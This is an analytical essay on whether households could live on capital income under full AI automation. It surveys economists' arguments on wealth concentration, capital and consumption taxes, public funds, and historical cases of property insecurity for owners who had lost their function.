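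Shares would do better if the companies' profits grew. A share paying $2,000 next year, with dividends rising by 25% a year indefinitely, would be worth $40,000 to a buyer who wanted a 30% annual return, because 2,000 / (0.30 − 0.25) = 40,000. If its dividends rose by only 10% a year, it would be worth $10,000. Trammell and Patel expect the dividends from a broad index fund to rise under full automation, though they accept that share prices might fall. If both happened, an owner who lives on the dividends would gain, but one who has to sell shares to pay for food could lose.

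Houses are a bigger problem, because they make up about half of the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. A cheap house is almost useless for making computers, robots or energy. Trammell and Patel point out that the median American house costs as much as 400 acres of Montana pasture. Most of the house's value comes from the building or from being near other people, and they expect both to matter less in an automated economy. The extremely rich might pay a fortune for the most beautiful beach, but even they wouldn't want a million ordinary houses around Kansas City. A homeowner may need less cash than a tenant because she pays no rent, but she can't count on growth to turn her house into an income.

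The recent stock-market boom gives some idea of how this could work. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by about 78% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Over the same three years, the median wealth of the poorest quarter of families more than halved after inflation, and that of families headed by someone under 35 fell by 23%. The economist Moritz Kuhn told Bloomberg, in an article that The Straits Times republished, that inequality has become "a race between the housing market and the stock market". However, Fakti.bg's *Wealth boom meets price shock in US*, which draws on Reuters, reports that the poorest half's wealth grew by about 10% between the end of Joe Biden's presidency and the second quarter of 2026. That was less than $0.5 trillion of the roughly $26 trillion that all households gained.

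Even people who own shares may not own the fastest-growing firms. Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They attribute this to the growing importance of ideas and software, which outsiders find harder to value than equipment. A firm that explained its technology to the public might reveal it to competitors. A large investor can pay experts to examine the firm, but someone with a retirement account can't.

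Suppose the average return on corporate capital is 30%, but private firms, with 19% of the capital, earn 60%. Public firms then earn about 23%, so $50,000 spread across the stock market brings in about $11,500 instead of $15,000. Ordinary investors also get some indirect exposure to private firms. Microsoft's shareholders, for example, own part of its stake in OpenAI.

Trammell and Patel gave Elon Musk's company xAI as an example of an AI firm that a sultan could invest in but an American saver could not. This exclusion isn't always permanent. SpaceX, which The Spokesman-Review describes as Musk's "rocket and artificial intelligence company", began selling shares on the stock market in June 2026, and the listing made Musk the first trillionaire. Savers who bought shares the week it listed could gain from its later growth, but they had missed the growth that made it so valuable.

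More expensive land could also use up a small owner's gains. If a tenant living on $15,000 a year spends $10,000 on rent and food, and those prices rise by half, she has nothing left for anything else. This may take a long time to happen. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at about 5%, with few signs of a rise, though they presume it will approach 100% if people eventually fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

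Debt could force people to sell before the high returns arrive. In the Fed's survey, 8.6% of families owed more than 40% of their income in debt payments, up from 6.5% in 2022. If their wages fell, these families would have trouble keeping their houses and shares, and any that sold their shares to pay the mortgage would miss the growth that followed.

### Why ownership would concentrate

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, is more about how wealth is divided than about whether people could live on what they own. Its title comes from Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which argued that the rich save more and earn higher returns than everyone else, so their fortunes pull further ahead until a war or a spendthrift heir breaks them up. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when owners accumulated more hammers, each hammer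 earned less and carpenters earned more, which limited accumulation by the rich. They cite a review of 77 studies that found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Under full automation, hammers would work without carpenters, and this limit on accumulation would disappear.

The first effect would be a large jump in income inequality. The Gini coefficient for American incomes before taxes and benefits is 0.42. If nearly all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, incomes would become as unequal as wealth is now. Trammell and Patel expect an even higher Gini coefficient, perhaps 0.95, because the rich own companies and the poor own houses. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

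Inequality would then keep growing if some people saved more than others. Suppose two people each have $50,000 and earn a return of 30% a year. One reinvests nine-tenths of her income, so her fortune grows by 27% a year. The other reinvests two-thirds, so his grows by 20%. After 30 years she has $65 million, about 5.5 times his $12 million.

He does well in this example, since his wealth has risen more than 200-fold. He also spends more than she does for the first 21 years, because he spends a third of his income and she spends only a tenth. The economist Tom Holden argues that inequality in consumption matters and inequality in wealth does not. By that measure, she is the poorer of the two during those years. But she controls more capital from the second year on, and the gap keeps growing.

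It is enough for Trammell and Patel's argument that some people keep saving more than others and earn the same return. The rich have historically saved a larger part of their income than the poor, but that doesn't have to continue.

Large fortunes also tend to earn higher returns. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, which he attributed to their access to better managers and a wider choice of investments. A fund with $10 billion can easily afford a $2 million study of a start-up, which a household with $50,000 could not pay for. AI might narrow this gap by making such studies cheaper or by helping small savers pool their money. Trammell and Patel think the outcome depends on whether those improvements outpace the growth of private firms, and they doubt that the gap will vanish.

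Today new entrepreneurs regularly become richer than people with old fortunes. A founder with an idea and no money can end up richer than her investors. If AI systems start and run the companies, the profits go to whoever owns the AI systems, and a person without money can no longer get rich from an idea.

Inheritance would matter more for the same reason. If an heir squanders a fortune today, the heir's children can still become doctors or start businesses. In an automated economy, those children would have almost no way to recover. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital. Charitable foundations could grow quickly too. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, which would hardly slow a foundation that earned 30%.

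Without wages, young people would lose their usual way of catching up with older people's wealth. At present they earn wages, save part of them and retire on the proceeds. Older people's savings also help them by paying for equipment that raises their wages. The median family headed by someone under 35 has $33,000, and the median family headed by someone over 75 has $504,000. That gap isn't alarming today because the younger family has decades of wages ahead of it. Without them, it would have to wait for an inheritance, and if people lived much longer it might wait most of a lifetime. Parents could prevent this by giving their children money earlier, and Trammell and Patel think they might.

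Poor countries would face a similar loss. For about 75 years they have grown faster than rich ones on average, because they had many workers with little equipment, and imported machines made those workers far more productive. If machines can run without workers, a large workforce will no longer attract investment. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Oil and minerals would help some countries, as they already help the Gulf states to attract data centres, but foreigners often own these resources, including about half of South Africa's. The claim that small holdings will be enough is therefore much weaker for families in poor countries, who may own a small plot of land and no shares.

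Trammell and Patel also advise people who want a meaningful share of this future to save as early as possible, try to invest in private AI firms and take unusually large risks, even though they will probably go bust. Someone who only wants a comfortable retirement would be foolish to follow this advice, because a modest holding that survives is worth much more to her than a small chance of a fortune.

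### Which assumptions the critics reject

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) mainly argues against the capital tax that Trammell and Patel propose, but he also doubts that owners of capital would ever receive all of the income. He points out that a rising capital share can stop at 70 or 80%. For it to approach 100% while people's work still has some value, capital has to keep accumulating without limit, so investors must always find another machine worth buying.

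He estimates that savers will postpone spending only for a return of 3 to 5% a year after depreciation. Fast progress makes this return harder to earn because it makes equipment obsolete. If an AI chip loses 30% of its value every year and savers want 3% on top, the chip has to earn 33% of its price each year. If returns fall below what savers want, perhaps because land runs short, people stop accumulating capital and workers keep some of the income.

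This argument is stronger on the shortage of land than on obsolescence. Unlike a worn-out chip, one that loses value because better ones have come out still does as much computing as before, and the next dollar saved buys more computing than the last. Obsolescence can therefore leave the owner of the old chip worse off while the economy keeps growing. Even the limit set by land might be so distant that ownership could concentrate for decades before the economy reached it.

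In Albrecht's model, savers earn only the 3 to 5% return they require once capital stops accumulating, so a household with $50,000 would receive $1,500 to $2,500 a year. It could not live on that, but it might not have to, because total wages can rise even while labour's share of income falls.

Other critics think the essay leaves out the changes that would matter most. The technology writer Ben Thompson, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, finds it odd that such capable AI would still obey people and today's property law. He also expects that if AI did bring abundance under human control, people's understanding of property rights would "shift considerably". If so, it would be a mistake to project today's ownership rules over a century of explosive growth, even if AI systems always obeyed people. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts about who will own galaxies, but a weaker objection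 to forecasts about the first ten or twenty years, when people would still hold the deeds and pensions they hold now.

Zvi accepts that extreme inequality follows from the essay's assumptions, and calls this "basic math". But he objects to assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that people will keep owning most of the capital, and that they will invest it sensibly when AI systems understand the economy far better than they do. Trammell and Patel had already responded to part of the second objection. They expect AI systems to give investment advice too, so two people with the same budget would get equally good advice.

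But good advice may not be enough for small savers. One reader of the essay argues that rapid change creates new forms of capital that no index fund covers, and that AI systems would identify them first. Savers usually use index funds to avoid having to guess which companies will succeed, but these funds can hold only what is for sale to the public. If the public could not buy most new wealth, a saver who followed good advice would still fall behind, though she might have enough to live on.

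Zvi also asks why falling behind should matter. He writes that he wouldn't mind other people owning galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now and his family never aged or died. Patel finds it hard to justify the heirs of Google's co-founder Larry Page owning galaxies because of investments made long before, even if everyone else has $10 million a year. This disagreement is about values, so a forecast of returns couldn't settle it.

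Zvi and Piketty are closer on power. Zvi thinks people are often right to fear inequality, because the very rich can use their money to influence elections, pardons and newspapers. Piketty believes politics can also change how wealth is distributed. In an email to the news service Stateline, quoted in The Spokesman-Review, he wrote that the present concentration of wealth is "all due to policies" and that politics can reverse quite quickly. If a household spends its whole $15,000 each year, its share of the country's wealth shrinks, but its members keep the same number of votes. Its future comfort could depend on how much influence those votes still have.

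## Taxes, transfers and public ownership for people with little capital

Many families own too little capital to live on the income from it, even at a 30% return. Erdil's fourth premise is that governments will support them. For developed countries, Barnett and colleagues base this on the past century of public spending. Spending on pensions, health care, housing, families and people out of work rose from a single-digit percentage of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35% now. As countries grew richer, they spent more on people for whom working is hardest or least useful. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to extend this support to everyone, much as machines once made families rich enough to send their children to school instead of to work.

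They also argue that the rich can't prevent redistribution. They report that campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote, and they reason that wealthy people would have abolished progressive income tax and large welfare programmes long ago if they could.

This is good evidence that the rich don't control tax policy, but it is mostly about taxes on wages. A company can avoid a tax by building its next factory abroad, while a surgeon has to emigrate to escape a tax on her salary. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* that taxes in the European Union take 37% of labour income but only about 20% of capital income. Trammell and Patel think governments tax capital less mainly because it can move. If the threat of moving it is enough, owners can keep taxes on capital low without winning elections.

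Redistribution could also become easier. Governments now limit taxes partly because people might work less or start fewer businesses, which would matter little if machines did the work and started the businesses. Trammell and Patel add that people tend to see income from inherited capital as less fair than income from work. Governments have also adopted new taxes before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, cites the introduction of modern income tax in the early twentieth century and the spread of value added tax in the century's second half. He describes such changes as sometimes belated responses to major shifts in the economy. A ten-year delay would do much more harm if wages collapsed in five years. This all assumes that voters would keep their political influence even if nobody needed their work.

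### Checking the $150,000

Barnett and colleagues estimate that the United States government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult an average of more than $150,000 a year if full automation raised output tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion. They call the tenfold increase very conservative.

The sum is right on those assumptions. American output is roughly $30 trillion a year, and there are about 270 million adults. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* puts taxes at about a quarter of output, which comes to $7.5 trillion. Ten times as much would be $75 trillion. If the government set aside $7.5 trillion of that for everything taxes pay for now, it could give each adult $250,000 a year.

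But revenue would not rise in proportion to output if wages collapsed and tax rates stayed the same. Labour receives about 52% of income in the EU, so at the rates above, taxes on labour and capital raise about 29% of output. If capital received all income, they would raise just under 20%, about a third less. A similar fall in the United States would take revenue from 25% of output to 17%. If output were ten times as large, that would be $51 trillion, enough for about $160,000 per adult after subtracting the same $7.5 trillion.

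The government could therefore keep the promise even if it lost the revenue from taxes on wages, provided that it could still collect today's rate on capital. Payments of $150,000 would cost 13.5% of the larger economy, a smaller share than developed countries already spend on social programmes.

Timing is a bigger problem. If output had only doubled when wages collapsed, the same calculation would leave about $10,000 per adult. An economy growing by 25% a year doubles in about three years but takes ten to grow tenfold, so people without capital might have low incomes for several years before output grows that much.

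Government budgets could come under pressure before that. Bastani and colleagues model an early stage in which machines take over another 5% of all tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%. Total wages rise by only 2.8%, while income from capital, which governments tax less, rises by 23%. People in this richer country want about 11% more public services, but providing them would widen the deficit by nearly 1% of output. Governments could provide 7.3% more without widening it.

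Governments could close the budget gap by tying cash benefits to prices or wages. Bastani and colleagues find that this would save more than enough, because benefits would then grow more slowly than the rest of the economy. Under full automation, though, wages would collapse, and so would pensions tied to them.

### What governments could tax

If wages were 5% of output, even a tax that took all of them would raise only 5% of output. Korinek and Lockwood would shift taxation to consumption. Suppose someone has $100 and can earn 30% by investing it for a year. With a 25% tax on purchases, she can buy $80 worth of goods today or $104 worth next year, so waiting still gets her 30% more. A 50% tax on her investment income would cut her return to 15%. The consumption tax therefore raises money from people who already have wealth without discouraging them from saving.

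In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, a very high consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would let everyone consume nearly the same amount without slowing growth. In practice, people would evade the tax or produce goods untaxed at home. A rich family could avoid much of the tax by having its own robots grow its food and build its furniture.

A consumption tax also collects little from owners who reinvest nearly everything. Trammell and Patel point out that these owners or their heirs will presumably spend the money eventually, but they might wait for a government that taxes consumption less. Meanwhile, they keep the capital and the power that comes with it.

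For this reason Trammell and Patel favour a progressive tax on capital, though they accept that it would slow growth more than it would today. Today, a country that starts saving less eventually grows as fast as before, but once machines can build more machines without people, growth depends directly on saving. In the earlier example, where the economy saves 30% of its output and grows by 20% a year, a tax that reduced saving to 25% would cut growth to 15%. After thirty years the economy would be less than a third of the size it would have been without the tax. People without capital might still prefer the tax, since a tenth of the smaller economy would be more than a fiftieth of the larger one.

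Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also recommend taxing capital, including computers and robots, because they expect capital owners to end up with nearly all income. As long as people still do most of the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid taxing the computers and robots that businesses use. The two papers differ mainly in which effects of a tax they consider. Growiec and colleagues compare how unequal incomes would be and leave people's saving decisions largely unspecified, while Korinek and Lockwood object to a capital tax mainly because it reduces saving.

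Korinek and Lockwood consider capital taxes for a later stage, in which AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest most of what the economy produces. Human consumption would then be too small to tax. They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest version, the government should take about 4% of this capital each year, the rate at which people are usually assumed to discount the future. Other standard assumptions raise the figure to about 11%.

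Taxes on land don't slow growth, because the amount of land stays the same whatever the tax rate. But they can't raise more than the land earns. If natural resources received 5% of American income, as they do worldwide, taxing away all of that income in an American economy ten times its current size would raise $15 trillion, or about $55,000 per adult. That would prevent poverty but leave most of the inequality. In practice the government would collect less, because it is hard to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax other things in fixed supply, such as radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and monopoly profits where officials can distinguish them from a fair reward for risk.

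Inheritance taxes probably discourage saving less than other taxes on capital. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. They suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. But if medicine greatly extended the lives of the rich, the government might wait a very long time to collect the tax.

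Some proposals tax AI more directly by charging for each token, the small unit of text that a language model reads or writes. Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to help at first but to raise less and less revenue relative to the size of the economy, as hardware becomes scarcer than software and hardware owners receive most of the income.

### Why capital could leave

A country that raised its tax on capital when others did not might soon have less capital. In an example from Trammell and Patel, an investor has the same amount of capital in each of two countries. One raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. If her return is 5% a year, it takes around a decade for her to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. If her return is 100%, it happens within a year.

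An owner can move production by letting old machines wear out and buying their replacements elsewhere. This happens faster if equipment quickly becomes obsolete. Factories today also stay where they are partly because skilled workers are scarce, but robot factories could operate almost anywhere, perhaps even at sea or in space.

Governments can still put pressure on tax havens. From 2010 the United States made Swiss banks give up much of their secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that hid American customers. This worked because the banks needed American business more than the United States needed them. Trammell and Patel warn that under full automation, the country that attracted the most capital could outgrow the rest of the world combined and ignore such threats. They have what they call a tenuous hope that AI might help governments monitor and enforce an international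 agreement.

Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Garman to make companies contribute to a public fund according to their sales in a country. Moving a factory would save no tax, because a company could avoid the contribution only if it stopped selling to that country's people. This gives a government some leverage as long as its people have money to spend. A poor country would have less leverage, as would one whose people had lost their wages and had no other income yet.

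### Giving people a share in advance

Governments could own capital instead of taxing its owners every year. A sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of a country's people, could buy shares in AI companies now and pay out the returns later. If it bought shares around the world, the country's people would receive income no matter where the companies built their factories. The fund could also afford to investigate private firms, which ordinary savers can't do.

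Korinek and Lockwood value public investment funds as insurance. The funds earn little if AI falls short of expectations, when people still have their wages, and a lot if AI makes wages collapse. But they have to buy shares early, because once investors expect a boom, share prices will already include much of the gain.

*Universal basic capital* would give each person capital instead of a regular payment. The government would need $13.5 trillion, nearly half of the country's current annual output, to give every American adult $50,000 of capital. At a 30% return, each adult's capital would earn $15,000 a year.

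A government could require companies to hand over shares instead of cash. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for equity taxes that would give the public part-ownership of generative AI firms. If a company issued the public new shares each year equal to 2% of its total, the public would own about 18% after ten years, and the company would pay no cash. Existing owners' stakes would still shrink, so investors who expected this to continue would have the same reason to invest elsewhere as under a capital tax. A single unexpected transfer would not discourage investment that had already been made, but owners could reasonably call it expropriation and fear another.

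Growiec and colleagues say people should not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes. Otherwise people who needed cash could sell theirs to richer people, and ownership would concentrate again. Like a household, the fund could keep its share of a booming economy only by reinvesting most of its returns, so it would have to decide how much to pay out.

Universal stakes grow with the capital stock, which gives them an advantage over a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. A fixed payment would soon become trivial in a booming economy, and Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby to keep any increases below the growth of their profits. They also note that no country has permanently adopted a universal basic income.

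In July 2025, Congress took a small step towards universal capital by creating investment accounts for children, with $1,000 from the government for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028. That $1,000 would grow to about $2,000 by the child's eighteenth birthday at a 4% annual return, or to more than $110,000 at 30%. The grant would not help adults who lose their wages before then.

### People in other countries

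Barnett and colleagues use Qatar to show how well a small group can live on the work of others. By their figures, migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, but most welfare benefits are open only to citizens. Citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. The analogy compares humanity to the citizens and AI systems to the migrants.

Qatar is a weaker precedent for taxing capital than it looks, because its wealth comes largely from natural gas reserves, which the state owns and nobody can move abroad. A government that depended on tax revenue from data centres would have to worry about companies moving them to other countries.

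The welfare of Qatar's migrant workers matters too, but the state's generosity goes mostly to citizens. People in countries that own little of the AI industry could be excluded in the same way. They might be worse off than the migrants, whom Qatari employers pay because they need their work. Under full automation, nobody would need to hire a builder from Nepal, and his family would lose the money he sends home.

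His own government would have little to tax. When Bastani and colleagues assume that foreigners supply all the new capital, budgets worsen even if public services don't grow, because the profits go abroad, where the owners spend them and may also pay their taxes. Growiec and colleagues observe that income going to foreigners has the same effect on a country's own inequality as income going to AI systems that own themselves. Taxing natural resources wouldn't close the gap either. Trammell and Patel think that even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, they probably wouldn't receive more than 5% of the world's income for a long time.

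Poor countries would therefore need money from richer ones, though not a large fraction of world output. The world produces roughly $110 trillion a year. If output rose tenfold, 1% of it would give the poorer half of humanity about $2,750 each per year, which would transform the lives of the very poor. But the United Nations' target for foreign aid is only 0.7% of national income, and few rich countries meet it. The rise in social spending that Barnett and colleagues describe is domestic, so it gives little reason to expect similar generosity abroad.

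AI companies could promise to share exceptional profits, including with people in other countries, through what is known as a windfall clause. They could also give stock to poor countries' public funds before those profits arrive. Taking the stock back would be harder than cancelling next year's aid, but it would be worth something only while the companies' home governments respected foreign owners' property rights.

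## What keeps property secure when its owners are no longer needed

A shareholder relies on the company to pay her dividends, and on a court to compel the company if it refuses. Her property is secure if she can justifiably expect other people to enforce her claim. Feeling confident isn't enough, because she may be wrong about what they will do.

Security is a matter of degree, and small risks matter more to someone who has no wages to fall back on. If an owner has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, her chance of losing it within thirty years is 26%. At 5% a year, it is 79%. A surgeon who loses her savings today can rebuild them by working, which she could not do under full automation.

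### Why people leave other people's property alone

The economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits. A bandit who passes through a village once takes everything he can carry, but one who settles there does better by taking only part of each harvest, because villagers who expect to keep the rest will plant again. If the village produces 100 a year, taking everything yields 100 once, while taking a quarter each year yields more in total by the fifth year.

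The villagers are safe because the harvest depends on their work. If machines farm the land, the ruler can take the fields and still collect 100 the next year. He would then spare the owners only if they did something else for him, such as investing their income better than he could, which a household that spends its whole income doesn't do.

A ruler who wants future revenue may still take what he can in an emergency. In 1672, Charles II of England stopped repaying his bankers. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the revolution of 1688 made property safer by giving Parliament and the courts the power to stop the Crown from doing this, after which lenders lent the government far more. Such rules can also protect owners who don't work, since a court that enforces a merchant's bond will usually enforce a widow's. But Parliament could impose them partly because the Crown needed money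 for its wars. Owners whose money the government doesn't need would have to find another way to make it follow the rules.

Owners may also protect one another out of fear. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, asks why the other 49 states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which comes to about $1 trillion excluding federal property. They have enough votes to change the Constitution and enough force to win a war. Assadi thinks some Americans hold back because they care about Alaskans, but that the main reason is fear. If Alaska's wealth were seized, everyone else would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing.

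The other Americans would also gain little from seizing Alaskans' property, about $3,000 each. They would lose more than that if the seizure lowered the value of their own property by just 1%. They would be much more tempted if Alaskans owned half the country.

In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, interviewer Daniel Filan doubts that this fear would protect people who produce nothing. He argues that an American can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's place, but people who do useful work could cut off those who don't and still feel safe themselves. Assadi answers that anyone who expects to stop being useful one day has reason to fear a rule that cuts off people who aren't.

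Some owners can seriously harm anyone who tries to take their property. Assadi points out that insurgents often do great damage even when they lose. Whether idle owners could do the same depends on their weapons and organisation, not on whether they work.

Finally, many people think it wrong to take what belongs to someone else. Moral norms can protect people who produce nothing, but they don't always favour owners. Assadi cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm on hunter-gatherers, who expected a hunter to share his kill. A skilled hunter who kept refusing risked ridicule, then exile, and finally murder. A sharing norm like that would feed people who don't work, but it wouldn't protect their ownership of capital such as data centres.

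### Owners who lost their function

Pensioners are the most familiar example of people who live on their claims without working. All of these explanations except the first apply to them. They have legal rights, they vote, their children care about them, and workers who cut today's pensions might be setting a precedent for their own. Because these protections all apply at once, it's hard to tell which matters most. Assadi doesn't want to rely much on the example, because people have special norms about the old.

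Pensions are also less secure than they look. Greece cut them repeatedly during the debt crisis that began around 2010. Even without a cut, a frozen pension loses about half its purchasing power in 14 years at 5% inflation. Under full automation, pensioners would also lose their most useful allies, the workers who expect to retire, and billionaires would have less reason to defend small pensions because they don't expect to need one.

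Japan's samurai lost their function abruptly. They were hereditary warriors who lived on stipends, which their lords paid mostly in rice. The government that took power in 1868 had to take over the stipends, and in 1873 it began conscripting commoners to fight instead. In 1876 it forced the samurai to exchange their stipends for government bonds. The bonds generally paid less than the stipends had, with the largest cuts for those who had received most, and inflation soon reduced what the interest could buy. Thousands of samurai rebelled in 1877, and the new conscript army defeated them.

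The samurai therefore lost much, but not all, of their income. The government had reasons to compensate them, since it feared revolt and many of its leaders were samurai. People who owned small amounts of capital in an automated economy might have no such allies in government. Former samurai could also become officials, teachers or policemen, whereas people who lost their property under full automation would have no jobs available. The samurai's failed rebellion suggests that resistance becomes much weaker once the state has other soldiers.

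India's princes fared better for a while. After independence in 1947, they gave up their states in return for annual payments, which the new constitution guaranteed. In 1971 Parliament amended the constitution and abolished the payments, though the princes kept palaces and other private property. By then they had already given up their territory and had little left that the government wanted.

### Owners who faced a far stronger party

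Assadi argues that even conquerors rarely take everything. After Spain conquered Mexico, the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. Some Indian royal houses held their lands throughout British rule. He added in the AXRP interview that the Mongols considered killing the people of China and turning their fields into pasture, but an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers instead.

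In most of these cases, though, the conquerors had a use for the people they spared. Assadi himself says that Spain kept Aztec nobles because they made Mexico easier to govern. The Chinese farmers survived for the reason Olson gave, that they could pay taxes every year. Neither reason would protect people whose work had no value. Leaving owners with something is also a low standard, since Spain's new subjects had to provide tribute and labour.

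Disagreement among the conquerors didn't save the Aztecs either. Patel reminded Erdil that Hernán Cortés had to turn back mid-campaign to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Cortés won and went on to conquer Mexico.

The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needs less land than hunting, and to give up the land this freed up in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". The Cherokees took up farming and modelled their government on that of the United States. White settlers moved onto their land anyway. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee territory, but nobody enforced the ruling. By the end of the decade the federal government had forced most of the Cherokees to move to what is now Oklahoma.

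Assadi calls this irrational, because other tribes could no longer trust American treaties and the wars against them became more costly. He may be right about the cost, but it didn't protect the Cherokees, because the settlers who wanted their land did not have to pay for later wars in the West. White landowners also had little reason to think they would be next, since the policy was clearly aimed at the tribes. Filan found the same weakness in the Alaska argument.

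Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was in the conquerors' interest. Rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population had lost many technologies by the time Europeans arrived. The settlers killed many Tasmanians in a brief colonial war and sent the survivors to a smaller island, where most of them died. The settlers wanted the land for sheep and had little need for the Tasmanians' labour.

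Assadi explains the outcome partly by the lack of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. But in the early 1830s a colonial agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded many of the surviving bands to leave their land, so some negotiation was possible. His other explanation, that the Tasmanians and the settlers had never shared a legal system, is stronger. People would enter an automated economy with deeds and shares that its courts already recognised. That is an advantage, but the Cherokees were forced off their land despite having treaties and a Supreme Court ruling in their favour.

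### Russia under war communism

Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy known as war communism, Russia's Bolshevik government nationalised industry without compensation, banned most private trade and requisitioned grain from peasants. Assadi cites this policy to show how much an economy suffers when property becomes insecure. He told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and called the episode perhaps the greatest economic catastrophe in Russian history.

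Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, reconstructed Russia's national income for these years. The changes below follow from their estimates for the territory that became the Soviet Union:

| | 1913 to 1917 | 1917 to 1921 | 1913 to 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale industry | −27% | −78% | −84% |
| Small-scale industry | −22% | −37% | −51% |
| Agriculture | −20% | −44% | −55% |
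| National income | −18% | −54% | −62% |

Assadi's 80% is therefore about right for large factories but too high for small workshops. Some of the fall since 1913 also came before the Bolsheviks seized power in late 1917. Markevich and Harrison agree that the collapse was Russia's worst economic disaster of the twentieth century.

Markevich and Harrison think confiscation did more damage than the Russian civil war, which was going on at the same time. Half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the fiercest battles, and output fell most in the industries the state had taken over. Peasants had no reason to grow more than they could eat if the state would seize the surplus. But confiscation may not have been the main cause. The records for 1918 are the worst of the period, and bad weather also reduced the harvests.

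Under war communism, peasants planted less grain because the Soviet state was seizing it. This is good evidence that expropriating people whose work you need reduces production, but robots would not produce less because their owner had changed. Taking property from people who produce nothing could still discourage other owners from investing, and this would matter more under full automation, when growth depends directly on saving. It would matter less if the government could invest the money itself.

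The Bolsheviks' retreat also depended on whom they needed. In 1921 they restored the right of peasants and small traders to sell their produce, but they did not return estates to the landlords or repay people who had lent money to the tsar. By 1928 national income was about 10% above its 1913 level, though income per head was still 3% below it. The economy might have grown more if investors had trusted the government, but it recovered most of its lost output without the government giving anything back to idle owners.

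### States that no longer need their people

Owners depend on courts and police, so they also depend on whoever controls the government. Trammell and Patel describe an argument by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. These workers could stop a factory by striking or bring down a government by revolting. Trammell and Patel attribute to Ben Garfinkel a version of the argument in which people lose political power once AI has taken away their economic power.

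An economy can depend on people's work without giving them a say. Patel told Erdil that, according to a historian he had interviewed, about 20% of the people under Roman control were slaves. Rome relied on their labour, but they couldn't legally withhold it. Workers gained influence when they could refuse to work and survive the consequences.

Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* bases a similar warning on states that live off oil or minerals. According to Ross's *Politics of the resource curse*, Hossein Mahdavy gave the term *rentier state* its modern meaning in 1970, as a state that receives large rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi later added that the money goes straight to the government and that few people help produce it. A government that can pay its soldiers with oil money has less need to tax its citizens, who then have less leverage to demand a vote.

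Drago expects governments and companies that get their revenue from AI to face the same incentives, with much higher stakes. They would earn nothing by educating people, employing them or supporting them when they are unemployed, so he predicts they would stop. *The Intelligence Curse*, a longer work Drago wrote with Rudolf Laine, adds that whoever held power at that point might keep it permanently, because nobody else would have a way to rise.

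Most published studies find that resource wealth harms democracy, but some credible ones find no effect, an effect only in certain conditions, or a benefit. Some researchers think the harm began only with the oil-price rises of the 1970s. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from. But Norway's government still taxes its people's wages, so it has never been as independent of them as a fully automated state could be.

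People can also lose political power without losing their income. Gulf monarchies such as Qatar give their citizens little political power but generous benefits. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced roughly $130 billion of extra spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Drago's prediction that rulers will stop supporting people they don't need is therefore too strong. But the king chose to spend that money, and citizens had no vote to stop him from reversing his decision. Equatorial Guinea's rulers have also had large oil revenues, yet most of its people have remained poor.

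Oil money often goes straight to the government, but in an automated state the profits of AI would go first to companies. A government that relied on taxes from those companies would depend on their large shareholders, and might protect them for the reason Olson gave. It would hardly need small shareholders. The poorer half of American households own less than 1% of company shares, so a government could lose their taxes with little effect on its revenue, but it would also gain little by taking their shares.

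In reply to the political argument, Trammell and Patel argue that people who aren't needed can still have power if they are "sufficient for destruction". They imagine a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless he receives $100,000 a year. They don't recommend blackmail, but they argue that many people might still be able to do serious damage after their work had lost its value, and that a society could deliberately turn this ability into a shared say in its laws. They compare this to people going to the gym, rather than back to ploughing, once work no longer kept them fit.

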